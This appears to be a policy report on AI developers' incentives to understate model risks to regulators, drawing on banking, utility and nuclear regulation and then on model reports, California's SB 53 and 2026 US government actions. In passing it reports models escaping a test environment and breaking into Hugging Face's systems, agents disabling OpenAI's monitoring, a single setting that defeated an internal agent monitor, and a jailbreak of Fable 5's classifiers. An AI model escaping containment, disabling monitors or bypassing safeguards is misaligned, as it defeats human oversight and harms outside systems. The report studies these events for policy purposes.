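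The supervisors also had hundreds of models to check, one at a time, and they did not see the interest rates. Proving that an approved model is biased takes years of data. AI auditors could have the same trouble if they check only whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, as Google has proposed for the first stage of its scheme. A developer can follow an approved testing procedure and still make every doubtful choice in its own favour.

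Competition did not protect the supervisors either. Banks that adopted the new method increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. Borrowers had no reason to object to a low risk estimate, because it made their loans cheaper to provide. In Charness and colleagues' experiment, competition reduced concealment by changing the relationship between the worker and the firm that might exploit what it learned. Competition for customers does not change a company's relationship with its regulator in this way when customers either never see the company's report or benefit from it. This weakens the argument that rivalry between AI companies will keep them open with regulators.

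These banks reported low risk because a fixed formula let them hold less capital immediately, so they were not strictly responding to a ratchet. Their behaviour is better evidence about self-reporting than about how firms respond to revised requirements. A ratchet would give them a second reason to underreport.

### Trading losses and a rule that revises itself

Banks also report the risk of the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. For these assets, the Basel rules did include a way to revise the capital requirement after results. Each bank states a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and it must hold capital of at least three times the average of that figure over recent weeks. If its actual losses exceed the stated level on five or more days in a year of about 250 trading days, the multiplier rises in steps to a maximum of four at ten days.

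Even with the penalty, a bank can gain by underreporting its risk unless a supervisor intervenes, for instance by withdrawing permission to use the model. Suppose that a bank's honest figure would be €10 million, which would require it to hold €30 million of capital. If it reports €5 million instead, its losses will exceed that figure on about 30 days a year, assuming that they follow a normal distribution. The penalty raises the multiplier from three to four, but the bank still holds only €20 million. It also gets the saving before the penalty, a trade-off that *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes.

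*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks' losses exceeded the amounts they had stated more often after their capital had fallen, when they had the most to gain from a low figure. The 2014 first draft estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in capital led to three times as many such violations in the following quarter. Underreporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when a regulator most needs accurate figures.

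A bank that has just lost capital may also be trading in unusually turbulent markets, where an honest forecast would fail more often. To separate this explanation from underreporting, Begley and colleagues used the steps in the penalty, where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly but market conditions do not. The results supported the view that banks underreported to save capital.

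Banks can often lower their reported risk without making a false statement. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks build their trading models and found that reported risk varied with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data. Banks with little capital tended to choose the less conservative options. An AI developer has similar freedom in deciding how many attempts a model gets at a hacking task or which tools the model can use, and the developer can defend each choice on technical grounds.

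The problem also occurs outside Germany and outside trading. When several banks make a loan together, they all assess the same borrower. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the banks with less capital reported lower risk, and that this held in comparisons of the same bank at different times.

In both kinds of lending, researchers found the bias by comparing banks' reports with something else the banks did or experienced. AI developers' actions provide similar evidence. If a company reports that a model is little help to hackers but lets only a few of its own staff use it unsupervised, a regulator should ask why.

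### Electricity prices in Chile

Utility companies often know the date of the next revision years ahead, which gives them a reason to time their improvements. Under a 1982 law, Chile sets the prices that local electricity distributors may charge every four years. A distributor that cuts its costs between reviews keeps the savings until the next one. The regulator then sets new prices based on the estimated costs of an efficient "model company". These estimates draw on the costs of real companies, so a distributor that has cut its costs can expect lower prices.

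The timing of a cost cut therefore matters. Suppose that a project saves a company 10 a year and costs 25, and that the regulator passes all the savings on to customers at the next review:

| Year of the cut | Savings kept until the review | Profit from the project |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 15 |
| Second | 30 | 5 |
| Third | 20 | −5 |
| Fourth | 10 | −15 |

A company that thinks of the project in the third year will wait until the review is over. It may also let its costs rise shortly before the review so that the new prices start higher.

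The incentive to cut costs is therefore strongest just after a review and fades as the next one approaches. A company that responds to this incentive will have its highest costs when the regulator reviews them. The pricing rules create these incentives, but this does not prove that Chilean distributors acted on them.

A longer gap between reviews weakens the ratchet, as in Weitzman's theory, but if the date is fixed, companies also know when the regulator will be looking. Under a fixed annual review, an AI developer might similarly release its strongest model just after the review, or postpone a difficult evaluation until after submitting the report. Four years would be an extremely long gap for AI, though, because at the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of task that models can complete would double about 13 times between reviews.

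### Nuclear plants that changed while under construction

Every US nuclear plant needs its own licence, much as an AI model would under a licensing system. In the 1970s, a company needed a construction permit, based on a preliminary design, and then an operating licence once the plant was nearly finished. It did much of the detailed design after getting the permit. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor kept learning about hazards and issuing new requirements, which engineers had to fit into half-built plants.

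Accidents prompted many of these changes. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire that burned electrical cables and disabled several safety systems. Five years later, the NRC adopted detailed fire rules that also applied to plants already operating. Operators had to keep a single fire from destroying the cables of duplicate safety systems, for example by separating them with a barrier that could resist fire for three hours. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC added requirements for control rooms, staff training and emergency planning.

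Each rule change could cost far more than the equipment it required, because it could delay construction. If a company has borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest to build a plant, a one-year delay adds $200 million in interest. Stricter rules were only one reason nuclear construction became so expensive. Interest rates were also high, many projects were badly managed, and weaker demand for electricity led some owners to slow construction themselves.

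The NRC mostly tightened its rules after it discovered dangers, whereas the regulator in ratchet theory tightens them after an operator does unusually well. An operator could not have avoided the Browns Ferry rules by hiding its own good performance. Companies feared committing billions to a design and then having the requirements change. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it discourages investment more than it discourages disclosure.

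### How the backfit rule works

The NRC calls a new demand on an existing plant a backfit, and it limits such demands through section 50.109 of its regulations, the backfit rule. In 1985 the commission rewrote the rule, replacing a weaker version from 1970. The rule covers changes to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organisation needed to run it, that result from a new regulation or from NRC staff interpreting an old one in a new way. Plants that received their construction permits after October 1985 are protected from the date of the permit.

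Before the NRC can impose a backfit, it normally has to show two things:

1. The change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security.
2. That increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for the plant.

The burden is on the regulator. An operator does not have to prove that its plant is safe enough without the change.

Three exceptions let the NRC require changes without weighing the costs. It can order a change that brings a plant into compliance with its licence, existing rules or the operator's own written commitments. It can order whatever is necessary for adequate protection of the public, the minimum level of safety that the law requires. And it can redefine what counts as adequate protection.

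The exceptions took their present form because of a lawsuit against the 1985 rule by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1987 because it did not make clear that costs should play no part in deciding what adequate protection requires. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988, and the court upheld it the following year. With this rule, the commission committed itself not to raise standards merely because something better had become available, but kept the power to act on a serious danger. This answers the objection that the regulator in the earlier licensing example would be wrong to keep its promise if the danger were severe.

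The rule still leaves operators some reason to hide good results. An operator that finds a very cheap way to make its plant much safer gives the NRC evidence that requiring it at other plants would be worth the cost. An operator that discovers a serious hazard can expect the exceptions to apply. The rule protects operators most when an improvement is moderate and expensive.

It is difficult to say whether the rule made operators more open. The NRC revised its incident reporting requirements at about the same time, effective 1984, so simply comparing the number of reports before and after would be misleading. The NRC also stationed inspectors at the plants, and depended less on what companies chose to disclose than an AI regulator does.

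AI models also have much shorter lives than nuclear plants. A plant can run for 60 years, so protection for existing plants is worth a great deal to its owner. An AI developer replaces its leading model within months and cares mainly about the rules for the next one, and a copy of the backfit rule would leave those rules open to change. The EU's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market offers similar protection, but it may not last long for a product its maker constantly updates.

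### How close is AI licensing to these cases?

The cases differ in how much the regulator, or the employer playing that role, could observe, how often it revised its demands, how many firms competed, and how much firms or workers lost through concealment.

| Case | What the regulator could see | Revision of demands | Competition | Cost of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory workers | Output, but not ability | After one period | None, until the researchers added it | Part of one period's pay |
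| German banks | Models and reports, and defaults later | Fixed formula, with new estimates for new loans | Many banks | Low |
| Chilean distributors | Reported costs | Every four years | Local monopolies | Savings delayed or lost |
| US nuclear plants | A great deal, with inspectors on site | Often in the 1970s, with limits from 1985 | Mostly regional monopolies | High, since a hidden fault could destroy the plant |
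| AI developers | Published reports and some outside tests | Slow for legislation, fast for case-by-case decisions | A few strong rivals | High for general ability, low for dangerous abilities and safety methods |

AI developers are most like banks in how much the regulator can see and how much they must give up to hide something from it. Developers design and run many of the tests themselves, and it is hard to tell whether they chose a method because it was cautious or because it was convenient. Banks also show that a company can compete fiercely for customers and still give its regulator a flattering picture. The outside evidence therefore best supports the prediction that developers will respond by testing and reporting selectively. It gives less support to the idea that they will hold back their models' general ability, because the workers who held back in the experiments gave up much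 less than an AI company would by selling a weaker product.

AI fits the other cases least well in how its rules are revised. A compute threshold can stay the same for years, like a regulated price in Chile, while officials who judge models one at a time can react within weeks, like the firms in the laboratory experiments. Developers may respond to both by staying under the threshold and being careful about what they show the officials.

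An AI regulator would have more trouble detecting biased risk estimates than the banking supervisors did. Thousands of loans come due every year, and enough borrowers default to expose a biased estimate eventually. Catastrophes caused by AI will hopefully be far too rare to test a developer's estimates this way. A regulator can still learn from smaller incidents and from tests that outsiders repeat, but a developer could understate a very small risk of a very large disaster for years without any result proving it wrong.

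## What do AI developers report, and what do they leave out?

If AI developers understate risks as banks did, their model reports should show signs of it. These reports, also known as system cards, describe a new model and the developer's tests of it. Researchers compared them with a checklist and with outsiders' tests and found large gaps, but the reasons for the gaps are much harder to establish.

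### Five ways to tell a regulator less

Suppose that a new model can complete six out of ten hacking tasks. Its developer can keep this from a regulator in several ways, which California's SB 53 treats very differently:

| Form | What the developer does | When SB 53 penalises it |
|---|---|---|
| False report | Publishes a score of three out of ten | When the false statement is material |
| Omission | Publishes its biology results but not its hacking results | When the law requires the missing document or incident report |
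| Delay | Publishes the score six months after the release | When the developer misses a legal deadline |
| Weak testing | Gives the model one attempt at each task and truthfully reports three out of ten | Only indirectly, if the developer claims to have followed a safety framework that promised better tests |
| Vague wording | Writes that the model has "some" hacking ability | Rarely, because a vague statement is hard to prove false |

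A developer can get a low score without reporting anything untrue, by testing a model only with its safeguards switched on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list this among selective practices, since the model could be far more dangerous once users get around the safeguards. They also give examples of companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

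### What the law punishes

California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers only, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The smallest developers covered by the fines have about $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is 0.2% of their sales for a year. If an honest report would lead to a rule costing such a company $50 million, one fine would not deter a false report even if the state were certain to discover it.

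Developers mostly go unpunished for weak testing because they choose their own tests and have no results to publish from the difficult ones they skip. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of the catastrophic risk assessments they conduct, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

The rules on incidents also leave room for developers to lawfully withhold some events. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but another developer might argue that a similar break-in, with nobody hurt, falls outside the definition. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*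 (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts in September to consider adding such cases.

Other laws come closer to addressing weak tests and partial answers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, and Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes both provisions. However, the Illinois auditor checks only compliance with the law.

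General consumer law may cover statements that AI laws do not. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, relying partly on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits that OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct. Those profits could far exceed SB 53's fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the case.

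Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint also cites problems OpenAI had disclosed itself, including agents that disabled the company's monitoring. A developer that expects its disclosures to be used as evidence in court has a reason not to report problems, even if the regulator never changes a rule.

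### Three reports on chemical and biological risks

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to draw up STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The checklist items include the number of questions in a test, human experts' scores and how the developer elicited the model's best performance. A STREAM score reflects the quality of the report rather than the test, so a developer can get full marks for a thorough description of a poor test.

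Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on three leading models from spring 2025. They counted the applicable criteria that each report met at least partly for a given test:

| Model | Criteria met at least partly | Example of a detail included | Example of a detail left out |
|---|---|---|---|
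| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | How OpenAI had changed a standard test of laboratory protocols | Margins of error on a virology test |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Human experts' scores on the virology test | A sample question from a private test about biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Margins of error on the virology test | Human experts' scores |

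Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met at least partly by one or more reports. Each developer could therefore have improved its report considerably by copying the others.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They did not include sample questions, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The missing account of elicitation matters most for a regulator, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether a low score means that the model lacks a capability or that the test failed to elicit it.

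Reed and colleagues also show how much difference it can make to leave out a comparison with experts. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its abilities were alarming. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors Gemini.

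OpenAI reported the same virology score, 59%, for o3 and an older model, o1. It used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit that created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden progress because both models had reached its ceiling. This doesn't show that OpenAI chose the format to hide progress, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report.

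These figures cover some of the most open companies of the time. Reed and colleagues chose the three reports because they were detailed, while some other developers had published no report on their flagship model or too little to grade. The grades involve judgement, although the researchers discussed disagreements and let the companies' safety teams respond before publication. All three models are now far behind the frontier, and the researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The reports came out before the EU's duties for the largest models began in August 2025 and before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the gaps did not breach either law.

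### Tests that run only "if regulation forces us"

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a similar pattern for other kinds of harm. It covered 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The researchers scored each source on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A topic scored 0 if the source did not evaluate it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result that readers could properly understand.

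Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This contrast probably exaggerates the difference in openness, because an academic writing a paper about bias will describe the bias test in detail, while a developer's report has to cover everything. Outsiders also cannot fill every gap, since only the developer knows how much energy a training run used or what it paid its data workers. Just 8% of developers' reports mentioned that labour.

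Reporting on some topics declined. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four sampled models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the same quarter of 2025. Developers had shown they could report this information, so a lack of suitable methods is unlikely to explain why so many stopped.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One, from a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad. A third, from a nonprofit, blamed a lack of research staff.

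The remark about regulation suggests that legal duties can produce tests that would not otherwise exist. This is consistent with the ratchet effect, because a company may run a test that the law requires but test the model less rigorously if a high score would bring further duties. The interviews are also weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because ten people cannot represent the industry and a company has different reasons to measure carbon emissions than to measure hacking ability.

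### The first year of SB 53

Since January 2026, large developers in California have had to publish their safety frameworks and review them every year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. The state can therefore learn about models that the public has never seen, but the developer assesses the risk and writes the summary.

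In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the think tank Carnegie, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) explain the reasoning behind this arrangement. Legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies help verify their claims. The purpose is to generate evidence for future policies, so a developer's filings may lead to new duties.

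California can punish a developer for a false statement but has limited means of discovering one. SB 53 does not require independent checks of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file. Newsom's September order asked for proposals for such checks. California had only recently passed two laws that set up a framework for independent organisations to do this work and a register of AI auditors, and the state's means of discovering false statements will stay limited until these are working. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

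The state's own advisers went further on 18 November, recommending that California set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also recommended expanding incident reporting and letting the state order a shutdown in an emergency. None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on 7 December, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

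California may therefore tighten its rules little more than a year after they took effect. But the advisers were responding less to anything unusual in companies' routine filings than to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. A developer with the vaguest possible filings would probably face the same proposals. Not reporting the incidents might have made more difference, but the companies whose systems were attacked could have made them public.

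### Is fear of stricter rules the reason?

A gap in a report may have nothing to do with regulation. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left out elicitation details because they could help attackers or were commercially valuable. They may have left out sample questions to keep them from leaking into the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. Some omissions may simply not have occurred to anyone as important. Each explanation predicts something different:

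| Reason for the gap | What goes missing | Would the developer tell an evaluator bound to secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of stricter rules | Results close to a threshold, or results that would justify a stricter one | Not if the regulator might find out |
| Security | Details that would help an attacker | Yes |
| Trade secrets | Methods that competitors could copy | Yes, if the evaluator could not pass them on |
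| Lack of staff | Whatever takes the most work | It would have little to tell |

The last column suggests a way to test whether secrecy explains an omission. STREAM lets a developer keep sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent third party, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. A developer that refuses this option cannot easily blame security or trade secrets. It might still lack the staff to prepare the material, but some of the missing details would take very little work to include. The experts' scores that Reed and colleagues added for Gemini 2.5 Pro were already public, so neither secrecy nor the work involved explains their omission well, though an oversight might.

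Timing would provide stronger evidence. If developers fear stricter rules, their reports should change soon after a regulator shows that it will use results to tighten the rules, and reports from developers outside its reach should not change in the same way. In an invented example, companies covered by a rule document 12 of 20 STREAM items before a revision and 9 afterwards, while other companies go from 10 to 11. The covered companies' reporting has declined by four items relative to the others'. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of trends they share, such as better reporting habits across the industry.

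Even then, a researcher would have to rule out other causes. New models might be more dangerous than old ones, which would give developers a better security reason to withhold details. The revised rule might require more documentation, which could hide a loss of candour elsewhere in the report. Companies may also react to a proposed change before it becomes law.

Gaps in testing or publication near a threshold would be harder to explain innocently, because security concerns should grow steadily with a model's capability, while fear of a new duty should be strongest where that duty begins. A researcher could check whether developers test less thoroughly or publish less when a model is about to cross a threshold. Scores might also cluster just below it, like the output of the workers who stopped at 28 or 29 envelopes.

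The small number of models makes it hard to detect manipulation of scores near a limit. Without manipulation, a model very close to a limit would be about as likely to score just above it as just below. Four such models would all score below it by chance about one time in 16, so that result would be weak evidence of manipulation. For eight models, the chance falls to about one in 256, but there may not be eight frontier models near the same limit at the same time.

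Neither Reed and colleagues nor Reuel and colleagues ran either of these tests. Reed and colleagues looked at one short period, and Reuel and colleagues followed reporting over several years without relating it to changes in the rules. Their results are consistent with developers hiding what might bring stricter rules, but equally consistent with staff being busy and lawyers being cautious. The study of German banks was better able to separate such explanations because it could compare estimates for the same borrower with and without an incentive to underreport. Researchers could make a similar comparison for AI using reports from before and after SB 53 took effect, or before and after any stricter law in 2027.

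### What evaluators can see from inside

An outsider with access to a company's systems can look for both a gap and the reason for it. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work at a developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to what its own risk assessors have. Charnock and colleagues describe two early cases, both involving METR.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to evade the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity and much less likely to monitor them. METR considered this flaw very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was previously unknown, so Anthropic could not have included it in a model report.

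That summer, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The first set of records was too limited, so they asked for a fuller one. But they could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Access inside a company helps evaluators detect several forms of strategic reporting. They can read a test's records to see whether it relied on weak attacks. They can also compare a written policy with what staff say they do, although Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

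Inside access also reveals unreleased models that public reports leave out, as in METR's later study of AI research at Anthropic. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included.

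Evaluators can also get information from several companies without working in their offices. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and how they monitored it. The answers included unpublished information, and METR could publish its report without the companies' approval. A company therefore could not choose the questions or suppress an unwelcome conclusion, but METR still had to rely on many of the answers.

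Anthropic's October 2026 terms for METR allow more access. CNA reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company laptops and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's permission to publish.

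Shortly before, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. The companies also choose their evaluators.

### Why demanding terms may drive developers away

No company has to accept evaluators on such terms unless a law requires it. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose careful developers to bad publicity and lawsuits while protecting those that refuse to take part. Courts can also force evaluators to hand over what they learn, as happened with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One.

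An invented example illustrates which developers would drop out. Suppose a developer gains 10 units of reputational benefit from hosting evaluators but loses 60 units if a serious fault is published. A developer that expects a 10% chance of this gains 4 units on average (10 − 6) by taking part. One that expects a 20% chance loses 2 on average, so it declines. If the right to redact sensitive details reduces the loss from a published fault to 40, the second developer gains 2 on average and takes part. A developer that expects a 50% chance declines either way.

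Milder terms therefore bring in developers with moderate problems, but not those with the worst ones. A regulator could treat a refusal as a warning, but not as proof of a problem, since a small company might refuse only because it cannot spare the staff. Charnock and colleagues note that developers who can decide when to hold a review may invite evaluators when they expect a favourable result.

One possible compromise is an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings but lets the evaluator disclose the purpose and dates of the review. This protects a developer less than it seems to, because if companies with good results usually publish them, readers will assume that a blocked report was bad. But the clause still withholds the details that a regulator would need to fix the problem, and a company with an alarming result may prefer being suspected to having the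 result confirmed.

Charnock and colleagues nevertheless recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. They want the evaluator to keep editorial control and to state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. These terms would make it much harder to omit information or word it vaguely, but a developer that fears what the evaluators might find would have even less reason to volunteer for assessment.

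## How did developers respond when the US government tightened control in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a released AI model, the first time it had done this to any developer. The record up to December suggests that developers mostly stayed open afterwards. They kept publishing alarming results and gave the government more information than before, although they and the government also kept a good deal from the public. Other developers had reason to say less, because Anthropic had publicised its own models' hacking ability more than its competitors had.

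| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic discloses the hacking ability of Mythos Preview and restricts access to it |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary reviews |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
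| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the export controls |
| July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for general release |
| 4 August | The White House shows selected companies a framework that it does not plan to publish |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses in encryption and told the government |

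### An order that ruled out licensing

Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find unknown software vulnerabilities and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to 12 American companies, later joined by about 40 more, so that they could fix their software before hackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic coordinated this programme, called Project Glasswing, with US security agencies.

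Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models crossed the threshold and so counted as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The access period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

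Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. That wording limits only what officials can do under section 3 and does not affect their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### What triggered the export controls?

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

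Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking ability of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

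The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

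Officials have disputed that Jassy's call was the reason. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, another part of the department, S&P Global (2026) reports. The accounts could both be true if the call brought the bypass to the attention of officials who then assessed it, but the assessment would have taken about a day.

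Some officials had also wanted controls before Fable 5 existed. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA still pressed for emergency export controls before the June launch. Anthropic was also fighting the Defense Department in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Amazon's finding was therefore probably the immediate trigger for a step that part of the government already favoured.

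The finding was modest. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, and all of them could do it. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can repeat the test on publicly available models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

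A bypass that reveals something minor today might still lead to something serious later. Anthropic answered that it had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique had got past the block only for requests of that kind.

### How Anthropic got its models back

The Commerce Department eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

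In exchange, Anthropic made three undertakings, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a letter seen by Reuters:

- It would look for security risks and deal with them before others raised them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to do these things or if circumstances changed. The second condition is broad enough to cover a new test result, so the letter leaves the government free to change its decision, which is almost the opposite of a commitment in the economic sense. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that he publicly said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5",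 and approving a model before the public can use it is what a licensing authority does.

Anthropic offered more than the letter required. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, computing power for research and prompt notice of significant bypasses. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but blocks harmless programming requests more often too. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did judge the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to withdraw the model so suddenly.

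### OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in stages

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before release. OpenAI agreed and at first gave access to about 20 partners. In a memo to staff, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

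OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. It also called the limited release the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

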